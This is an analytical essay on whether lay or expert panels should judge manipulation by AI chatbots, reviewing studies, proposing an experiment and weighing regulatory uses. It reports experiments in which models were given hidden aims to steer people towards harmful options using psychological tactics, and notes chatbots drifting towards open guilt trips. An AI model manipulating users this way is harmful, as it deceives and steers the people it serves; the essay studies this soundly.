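Human panels are slow, so the largest sets of verdicts come from software. Akbulut and colleagues gave some models a hidden goal and told them to use manipulative cues to reach it. They gave other models the hidden goal but instead told them not to deceive anyone. An AI judge checked the replies for eight manipulative cues and found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the first group and 8.8% from the second.

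The AI judge matched professors' labels 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but matched human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set. Experts also labelled a small number of the harder replies. Their alpha with the AI judge was 0.15, compared with the −0.046 with lay raters described earlier. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the judge has captured a "more stable, albeit conservative" version of the cues.

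That may be too generous. An alpha of 0.15 is still close to chance, and the hard replies were the ones an earlier version of the judge had flagged. If lay people object to something that no version of the judge detects, that part of the test would not have included it. The result does suggest that, on the flagged replies, the judge was a little closer to these experts than the lay raters were.

The choice of cues also affects what a high score means. The most frequent cues were appeals to fear, insults aimed at outsiders, and appeals to guilt. People were *less* likely to change their minds or take the action the model was promoting in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. This doesn't show that guilt backfires, because the model may have used it when someone was already resisting. But a panel like Omar's, which ignored open guilt trips, would lower the score by leaving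 out a tactic that tended to accompany failed persuasion.

Yue and colleagues compared 13 language models. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies and added up the scores. Four models averaged above 30 out of 150. Since every strategy has equal weight, a system that used only emotional blackmail could score no more than 10, while one that mixed mild flattery, vagueness and feigned weakness could easily score more. The ranking may therefore mislead readers who think emotional blackmail is worse than the other strategies.

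The human annotators and the AI judge used the same 15 scales, and both could read the model's written reasoning, which the simulated user couldn't see. A panel given the transcript without that reasoning would know less about what the model was trying to do, and might reach different verdicts even with the same concept of manipulation and the same standards.

### When nobody judges the transcript

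Some experiments call a conversation manipulative because of the instructions researchers gave the AI. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems with one of three AI agents. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

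The researchers didn't ask participants whether the agent had an ulterior motive, but some brought it up when they gave feedback.

| | Helpful agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Money: found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
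| Emotional problems: found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

Every conversation with the second and third agents involved manipulation by the researchers' standard, but fewer than a third did going by what users volunteered. For emotional problems, the differences between agents in what users volunteered could easily be chance. The users' figures are probably too low, because people can notice something odd and not mention it. Suspecting a motive is also different from deciding that you have been manipulated. The two manipulative agents still changed people's choices. With emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases after talking to either of them, and in 13% after talking to the helpful agent.

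The two manipulative agents did about equal harm, but in conversations about money more people were suspicious of the one with the tactics. An outside panel that looked for recognisable tactics might therefore judge that agent more harshly, while a panel that knew both agents' instructions might see little difference. Sabour and colleagues didn't show the transcripts to either kind of panel.

### Lay people and experts with the same material

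The best evidence on how lay and expert verdicts differ would come from giving both groups the same AI conversations. Akbulut and colleagues did this on a small scale, but they supplied definitions of the cues and asked whether each cue was present, without asking either group for an overall verdict. No published study seems to have asked both groups for overall verdicts on the same conversations, so the size of the difference is unmeasured.

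Keleher, Westin and colleagues (2022), in *How Well Do Experts Understand End-Users' Perceptions of Manipulative Patterns?*, made a similar comparison with pictures of websites and apps. They recruited 115 ordinary users and 27 people who knew the research on manipulative design. Both groups read the same definition, which described tricks that get people to do things they didn't mean to and that earn companies money at users' expense. They then said whether each picture fitted it.

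The users identified about half of the manipulative designs. The experts identified more, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the groups are alike, because each person saw only six of the 18 pictures, so only about nine experts judged each one. Keleher and colleagues also acknowledge that no picture had an absolutely correct answer.

Some of the disagreement probably arose because assessors believed a false claim or missed a detail, not because they understood "manipulative" differently. Most users accepted a picture with a false claim that only a few items were left, and many seem to have believed it. More than half of the experts accepted a design that made prices hard to compare by using different units, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the units.

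The experts also predicted how ordinary users would describe the designs, and they expected much more negative descriptions than the users gave. So a company can't find out what a lay panel would say by asking experts to guess.

Research on empathy gives an idea of how large the effect could be. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares expert and crowdworker judgments of the same conversations. In one dataset, crowdworkers saw strong signs in 50% of conversations that the listener had understood the other person's experience, while experts saw them in 20%.

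If judgments of manipulation varied that much, changing the panel could more than double a chatbot's score. But people hope to find empathy and are on guard against manipulation, so the gap could be smaller or go the other way. A gap in the overall rate also wouldn't necessarily change which of two systems looked worse, because that would require the groups to disagree more about some tactics than about others.

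### An experiment that would measure the effect

Researchers could measure how the choice of assessors affects verdicts by varying both who judges and what standard they use. Lay people and experts would read the same AI transcripts. Within each group, a random half would answer "Was this manipulative?" using their own understanding of the word. The other half would study a definition with worked examples and say whether each transcript met it.

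Suppose the supplied definition counts open emotional pressure as manipulation. The table gives invented percentages of people who call an open guilt trip manipulative.

| | Own concept | Supplied definition |
|---|---|---|
| Lay assessors | 70% | 70% |
| Expert assessors | 40% | 70% |

The 30-point gap disappears when everyone uses the same definition, which suggests that the groups started with different concepts. If the experts had stayed at 40%, the likelier explanations would be a stricter threshold, different beliefs about persuasion or differences in what they noticed. They might also have refused to set aside a definition they had spent years defending, so the researchers should ask them afterwards how they decided.

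An experiment on hate speech suggests that a definition can help assessors agree if the instructions are thorough. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), people who said whether they personally found posts hateful showed little agreement (a kappa of 0.20), while a group with detailed guidelines reached 0.78. A third group, with little instruction, reached 0.15 and seemed to fall back on personal opinion. A one-sentence definition of manipulation might therefore leave Ruth and Omar voting much as they did before.

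The experiment would need to supply at least two definitions of manipulation, one that requires hidden influence and one that doesn't. With only one, the researchers might choose the definition that lay people already use and conclude that lay people are better at following instructions. They should also recruit philosophers and persuasion scientists as separate groups and report how the votes are spread within each. If half the philosophers always count open guilt trips as manipulation and half never do, the group's average of 50% doesn't describe any individual philosopher's votes.

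The transcripts should include lies, open guilt trips, selectively presented facts and some honest arguments, mixed in different proportions for two systems like X and Y. Without honest arguments, an assessor who calls everything manipulative would look very perceptive. A short note with each transcript could explain what the system's designers knew and what was left out, so that fewer disagreements come from guesses about the facts.

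Finding enough experts would be hard. If each person judged one transcript, researchers would need about 90 people in each of the four groups, including about 180 experts in total, to have a good chance of detecting a 30-point change in the gap. For a 20-point change, they would need about 400 experts. Having each expert judge several dozen transcripts would be more practical.

The most useful result for a regulator would be how often the ranking of the two systems changes with the panel. Researchers could draw thousands of random five-person panels from the lay assessors and from the experts, and count how often a lay panel and an expert panel disagree about which system is worse. They should do the same for pairs of lay panels, which will sometimes disagree too. If lay and expert panels disagree 30% of the time and pairs of lay panels disagree 25% of the time, whether the regulator hires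 experts matters much less than which five people are on the panel.

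## Whose concept a panel should apply

An experiment can show a regulator how often lay and expert panels rank two chatbots differently, but not which ranking to believe. If Ruth and Omar each find a different system manipulative because they have different concepts of manipulation, somebody has to decide whose concept to apply. The panel could use the folk concept, an expert definition, or a new definition written for the job. Or experts could establish what each message did and leave lay people to judge whether that was acceptable.

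The choice of concept is partly separate from the choice of panel members. A lay assessor can follow a philosopher's definition, and an expert could try to apply the lay concept, though Keleher and colleagues' results suggest that experts would be bad at guessing what lay people count as manipulation.

### The ordinary concept

Someone who wants the panel to apply the folk concept can offer three premises:

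- The regulator will announce the verdict in an ordinary word, and the public will take that word in its ordinary sense.
- The people exposed to an influence should set its limits.
- Rules gain legitimacy when they follow public norms.

The premise about the word is hard to reject. Suppose the regulator uses a definition that requires hidden influence and announces that Martin's app is "not manipulative". Readers will conclude that the app doesn't do what they call manipulation, although it may be sending his guilt trip to every bereaved customer. They would then believe something false, even though nobody lied to them.

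One objection is that "manipulation" has no single ordinary sense, since Ruth and Omar both speak ordinary English and use the word differently. Muir and colleagues' participants disagreed a good deal about persistence but mostly agreed about guilt, so the objection is fair for persistence and weaker for guilt. The regulator could also avoid the word and report only that the app appealed to guilt in 20 of 100 conversations. This would mislead nobody, but reporters would still ask whether those appeals count as manipulation.

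Letting the people exposed to an influence set its limits has democratic appeal, but it settles what companies may do, not what "manipulation" means. The residents of a street can set its speed limit without agreeing on what "fast" means. Similarly, people exposed to guilt trips could agree that they are manipulation and still decide to allow them. A panel may also consist of the wrong people. A random sample of adults will include few of the people most relevant to this kind of influence, such as those who talked to a chatbot every night while a parent was dying.

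Leszczyńska applies the argument from public norms to American consumer law, which bans "unfair" trade practices without listing them all. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban, once considered immorality when deciding what was unfair. It dropped that test in 1980, but she counts seventeen states that still use something like it. Courts in those states have to know what the public considers immoral. She argues that judges and officials will struggle to guess this while companies keep inventing new tactics, so it is better to ask people.

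She also describes two rival views. On the first, the law is most valuable where consumers fail to condemn a practice because of errors in their own thinking. On the second, law and norms shape each other, so public opinion about a practice depends partly on what the law has allowed.

The first rival view identifies a weakness in the premise, because public norms can rest on false beliefs. People may tolerate a tactic because they overestimate their ability to resist it. In Leszczyńska's dating-app experiment, participants found daily reminders no less acceptable than a single neutral one. That may be sensible, since a reminder is easy to ignore, but they may also have grown used to apps that pester them. If norms follow common practice, a company can make guilt trips acceptable by sending enough of them, and a panel that follows the norms will then clear a message it once condemned.

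She tried to account for ignorance by asking participants how easily they could tell how each practice would change users' behaviour, and her main results held when she took their answers into account. Participants who found it easier to see how a practice worked also thought it a bigger threat to freedom, but they didn't find it less acceptable. This finding was exploratory, and people can wrongly believe they understand a tactic. Still, it suggests that explaining tactics to a panel might change what its members see in a message more than what they find acceptable.

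The premises about exposure and legitimacy therefore support letting the public decide what companies may do to people. Only the premise about the word "manipulation" supports using the public's concept of it, and that premise no longer applies if the public never hears the verdict described with that word.

### An expert definition

The case for experts also has three premises:

- Manipulation is a technical concept that takes training to grasp.
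- Trained people judge cases more reliably than untrained people.
- Assessors can apply explicit criteria consistently.

Jongepier and Klenk, citing the philosopher Thomas Pölzler, raise the possibility that manipulation is a technical concept, but they don't assert that it is. Teenagers accuse each other of manipulation without any training. People do defer to experts on the meaning of some ordinary words. For example, someone who calls a spider an insect will usually take it back when a biologist objects. But if a philosopher told lay people that an open guilt trip can't be manipulation because it isn't hidden, they would probably conclude that the philosopher was wrong about manipulation, and several other philosophers would agree with them. Researchers could easily test whether lay people defer in such cases.

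Sytsma and colleagues explain that philosophers sometimes defend themselves against surveys by arguing that lay people's answers reflect a different concept from the one philosophers care about. That may be a good reason for a philosopher to ignore Ruth's vote, but it is a poor one for a regulator, because a verdict in the philosopher's sense would use Ruth's word to mean something other than what she means by it.

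The premise about explicit criteria is true, but it is a reason to use criteria rather than experts, since a lay assessor with good instructions can apply them too. Somebody also has to pick the criteria, and the expert accounts led to conflicting verdicts on all six of the copywriter's messages to Martin. Jongepier and Klenk add that the intuitions behind such accounts may be peculiar to philosophers from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Where grown children are expected to obey their parents more, people might think Janice's father was only doing what a father should. Many lay samples have the same weakness, though Osman's largest collection of examples came from 27 countries.

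### Whether philosophers' judgments are steadier

The remaining premise is that trained people judge cases more reliably. Experimental philosophers have found that lay people's answers to thought experiments can depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as which story they read first. Some philosophers reply that this doesn't threaten philosophy, because trained philosophers' judgments deserve more trust. This reply, known as the *expertise defence*, can be tested.

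Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two stories about a runaway boxcar heading for five people. In one, somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, somebody stops it by pushing a hiker into its path or by pulling a lever that drops a person there. Respondents rated how morally good or bad each act was.

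The share of respondents who rated the side track the same as pushing the hiker was 24% when the side track came first and 45% when the push came first. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two stories the same rose from 26% to 56% when the side track came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. The difference between those two groups of philosophers could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that specialists are less affected by order.

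Wording mattered even more. In another story, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Across this story and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when the same options were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the respondents to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These respondents took nearly twice as long or longer, but order and wording affected them just as much.

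An expert panel could have the same trouble. An assessor who has just read a vicious lie may judge Martin's guilt trip differently from one who reads the guilt trip first. An organiser can easily deal with order effects by giving each assessor the transcripts in a different random order. The effects of wording are harder to remove because somebody has to describe the case.

Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* questions what such experiments measure. It criticizes earlier studies, including one that Schwitzgebel and Cushman published in 2012. Philosophers have read, taught and argued about runaway trolleys for years, so even a philosopher with thoroughly biased intuitions should repeat her old answer. Because some didn't, Rini suspects that the studies caught fleeting reactions rather than the considered judgments on which philosophers build theories. She also points out that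 the order of the stories seemed to affect only a minority, 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethics specialists, when they went on to judge a general moral principle.

The later experiment is a partial reply to Rini, because philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion about the cases beforehand were no steadier than the rest. But Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from using them better. A philosopher might have the same gut reaction as anyone else, notice that it is shaky, and leave it out of her theory. The evidence on this is mixed. In the 2012 study, the order of the stories changed how many philosophers then accepted that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect (62% against 46%), but Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for the same effect in their later experiment and didn't find it.

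Philosophers do a little better in some newer results. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports an experiment that tested five kinds of irrelevant framing on moral philosophers and lay people. Framing affected both groups, and the effect looked larger for lay people, but the difference was not significant. In one story, a man can save five swimmers by luring a shark away, but the shark will kill a fisherman on its way. Lay people's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, while philosophers' answers showed no significant change. One of the researchers acknowledged in the comments that this result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage with some kinds of case, but that only testing can show which kinds.

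Training may also teach answers rather than skill. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023) describes a study in which Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed philosophy students in Warsaw for three and a half years. Around the time of their ethics course, the students changed their answers to two famous moral thought experiments but not to a third. The researchers found no persuasive sign that studying some cases changed judgments about cases the class hadn't discussed. They think the students mostly adopted the textbook verdicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because the students were undergraduates rather than professors, and the comparison group of cognitive science students had also taken some philosophy. But if the finding holds for manipulation, an expert panel would be consistent about Iago and Janice's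 father, because its members have read about them, but would judge new kinds of company messages no better than anyone else.

Another study, quoted in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* (2022), found that philosophers and lay people use language differently, but that these differences did not make the philosophers' judgments appreciably more accurate. Researchers are still working on the question, and Bauer (2026), in *Survey*, relayed a request for philosophers to take part in a new study by Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe.

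Another objection to the expertise defence, described by Sytsma and colleagues, is that people need reliable feedback to develop expert intuition. A chess player who misjudges a position loses the game, but a philosopher who misjudges the case of Janice's father never finds out. Persuasion scientists get some feedback, because an experiment can show that a tactic they believed in doesn't work, but no experiment will show that they have used the word "manipulative" wrongly.

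All these studies used moral dilemmas or other philosophical puzzles, and none tested specialists in manipulation on cases of manipulation. They also leave room for a more modest defence. In a chapter for the *Compact Compendium of Experimental Philosophy*, the philosopher Theodore Bach argues that a judgment can be biased and still reliable. A bathroom scale that reads a pound heavy in damp weather, for example, is biased but still better than guessing. Bach also argues that critics overlook how much philosophers reflect on cases and argue about them with one another.

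Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, defends the still more modest claim that philosophers can be "weak" moral experts. A weak expert knows the main moral views and can work out what follows from each, which philosophers spend years learning to do. Other people can then compare the drawbacks of each view and choose. The argument doesn't assume that any philosopher is a "strong" expert, who would know which view is correct.

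On a panel, a weak expert could point out to Omar that if manipulation must be hidden, then Janice's father didn't manipulate her, and neither does anyone who sulks openly until he gets his way. Omar might accept that or change his mind. The experiments on order and wording don't count against this kind of help, because Omar can check the inference himself. But such help is a reason to have philosophers advise a panel, and not much of a reason to let them vote in place of everyone else.

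### A definition written for the purpose

The organisers could design a concept instead of looking for the right one. Philosophers call this *conceptual engineering*, which means revising or inventing a concept to do a job rather than describing the concept people already have. The argument for it is that the panel has to settle the disputed cases, but neither lay people nor experts have a single concept that settles them. A published definition is also easier to check and criticise than one in an assessor's head.

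Jongepier and Klenk's comparison with mountains gives the idea some support. A mapmaker who needs a cut-off between hills and mountains has to choose one, and nobody would say she is wrong about what a mountain is. Similarly, an organiser could decide that a message is manipulative if it presses on guilt, fear or loyalty without addressing the person's stated reasons, or if it leaves out a fact that would have changed many customers' decisions. Under that rule, Martin's guilt trip and the list that omits the cheaper plan are manipulative, but the joke about the other customers isn't. Companies could test their own chatbots against the rule, and a panel could apply it again in two years.

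A critic could reply that the panel doesn't have to settle every case, since it can report a seven-to-five split. Reporting the split is more honest for a single message, but less useful to someone who has to decide whether to fine a company. The critic could also say, correctly, that some vagueness returns, because the panel still has to decide how many customers count as "many".

American law, for example, gives the ordinary word "unfair" a technical meaning. Since 1980 the FTC has called a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Leszczyńska describes how the FTC has since widened what it counts as injury to include harms such as the time and effort people spend removing unwanted software. The concept has changed, as a folk concept might, but lawyers can trace each change in a published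 decision.

Several states have also defined "dark patterns", the trade's name for tricky interface designs, as designs with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making, or choice". This settles the old dispute over whether intent is required, since the definition doesn't require it. But philosophers still disagree about whether a guilt trip subverts autonomy, and the definition doesn't resolve that.

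The main drawback of a technical definition is that the public will still understand the word in its ordinary sense. When the FTC dropped immorality from its unfairness test, it reasoned that truly unethical conduct would almost always injure consumers anyway. But Leszczyńska's participants objected to the roach motel even when it did no further harm, so a practice can be unfair in their sense and not in the FTC's. "Manipulative" would carry the same risk, with worse consequences, since most people hear it as an accusation. A company could make headlines for manipulation over something few readers would call manipulative, or be cleared of it over something most of them would.

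An invented term such as "pressure score" would avoid this, at least until a journalist put it in everyday language. It would also attract less attention, which most companies wouldn't mind but some regulators might regret.

Designing a definition also moves the argument from the panel to whoever writes the definition. If the company that makes Martin's app writes it, the company will probably leave out open guilt trips. The organisers still have to answer to someone for what they include, and the lay and expert arguments apply to them just as they did to the panel. The advantage is that the dispute happens once, in public, before anyone knows which chatbot will come out worse.

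### Experts for the facts, lay people for the judgment

The natural compromise seems to be to divide the work. Experts would find out what a tactic was and how it works, since that takes training and evidence. Lay assessors would decide whether it is acceptable, since that means weighing values, on which experts have no special authority. This assumes that the two tasks are separate.

*What do experts know* makes a similar point about lockdowns. Epidemiologists know how a virus spreads, but a lockdown also affects people's income and can leave those who live alone seriously depressed. Anyone deciding whether to impose one has to weigh all these effects, and epidemiologists can't work out from their knowledge of viruses how much loneliness a saved life is worth. Someone who simply defers to them is relying on partial expertise.

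Martin's guilt trip is an easy case for this arrangement, partly because the experts can add little to what a careful lay reader could find alone. They would report that the message is open about its aim but doesn't address his reason for leaving, and that nobody knows whether it changed his decision. The assessors then decide whether a company may treat a customer that way. Ruth says no, and Omar says it is tacky but allowed. They still disagree, but they now know that they disagree about what is acceptable.

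Experts are much more useful when the concern is which facts a message includes. A lay assessor who reads the list of Martin's favourite features can't tell that a cheaper plan includes all of them, but someone with access to the company's price list can. However, every message leaves out nearly all the facts it could include. An expert who reports that the message left out the cheaper plan, but not that it left out the app's carbon footprint, has already decided that Martin was owed one fact and not the other. So the expert's half of the work includes part of the value judgment.

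A test could reduce how much the experts have to rely on their own judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of customers renew the expensive plan after reading the list as written, and 15% do so when the list mentions the cheaper plan. The experts can report those figures without calling the omission misleading, and can follow a fixed rule to report any omission with an effect of that size. Lay assessors would still have to decide whether the company should have mentioned the plan. Someone would also have to choose which omissions to test, but both sides could suggest some.

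The arrangement also depends on whether experts can describe a tactic neutrally. Leszczyńska avoided the term "dark patterns" because it already implies disapproval, and gave her participants plain descriptions with pictures. A grey button is easy to describe this way, but "guilt trip" is already a criticism, and the alternatives favour one side or the other. An expert could write that the app "exploited his father's death", that it "reminded him of a difficult time", or that it "mentioned that he had used the app every night in March, when his father was dying". The last is the fairest, mainly because it stays close to what the app wrote.

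In Horvath and Wiegmann's shark case, a few words about saving or killing affected the lay people's answers. An expert who controls the description of a message may therefore have much control over the verdict without voting. The assessors should at least read the original message as well as the experts' account of it. The organisers could also ask the company and one of its critics to write rival descriptions, and give each to a random half of the assessors. If the two halves reach different verdicts, the organisers should report both rather than claim that the panel has decided.

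Juries already hear expert witnesses and then reach their own verdict, and some governments have asked citizens' panels to do the same with questions of policy. There seems to be no published trial of such a panel on manipulation by AI systems. A useful trial would run several panels, each hearing a different philosopher. If every panel adopts its philosopher's view, much as the Warsaw students apparently adopted their textbooks' verdicts, the lay assessors are adding little of their own. If the panels reach similar verdicts anyway, the public has some reason to regard those verdicts as its own.

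### What the verdict is for

The right concept depends on how the panel's verdicts will be used, because mistakes have different consequences in different uses. When a company trains a chatbot on the verdicts, the chatbot will drift towards whatever the panel lets through. If the panel counts only hidden influence as manipulation, the chatbot may end up guilt-tripping people openly. It makes sense here to label each tactic separately and to discourage any that either Ruth or Omar would condemn. Experts should also point out omissions, or the chatbot will learn to leave out information that lay assessors wouldn't notice was missing. With a standard this broad, the company will lose some harmless jokes, and it might also produce a chatbot that won't tell a man that his family would be upset if he skipped his cancer screening.

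A regulator who *compares* chatbots needs to apply the same standard to every chatbot, every year. A written definition suits this better than a folk concept, which may soften as people get used to a tactic. Two reasonable concepts can reverse the chatbots' ranking, so the regulator should also publish the count for each tactic. Readers who think like Omar can then leave out the open guilt trips.

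The case for using the folk concept is strongest when the purpose is to inform the public. If the announcement will say "manipulative", lay assessors should decide whether the word fits, after hearing what the message left out. The regulator should also publish how the assessors split. "Eight of twelve people thought this was manipulative" is easy to understand and doesn't overstate their agreement.

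If a verdict can lead to a penalty, a company needs to know in advance what it could be fined for, which favours explicit criteria. That doesn't rule out ordinary words, since courts have long asked juries whether somebody behaved reasonably. But a company can find out what a statute covers more easily than it can predict how a jury will use a word. The public also has a say, because the state enforces the limits in its name. Leszczyńska proposes a mixture in which the law could count a serious threat to consumers' freedom of choice as unfair even without tangible harm. She would tie the assessment of that threat closely to how consumers themselves see it.

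Verdicts also tend to be reused for purposes other than the one they were collected for. A company may publish the broad labels it used in training, and a journalist may then report that its chatbot "manipulated" users in 35% of conversations, even though most readers would have objected to only half of those. Conversely, a company that passes a narrow test for hidden influence can advertise a chatbot that "does not manipulate", and Martin would have no way of knowing that the test didn't count guilt trips.
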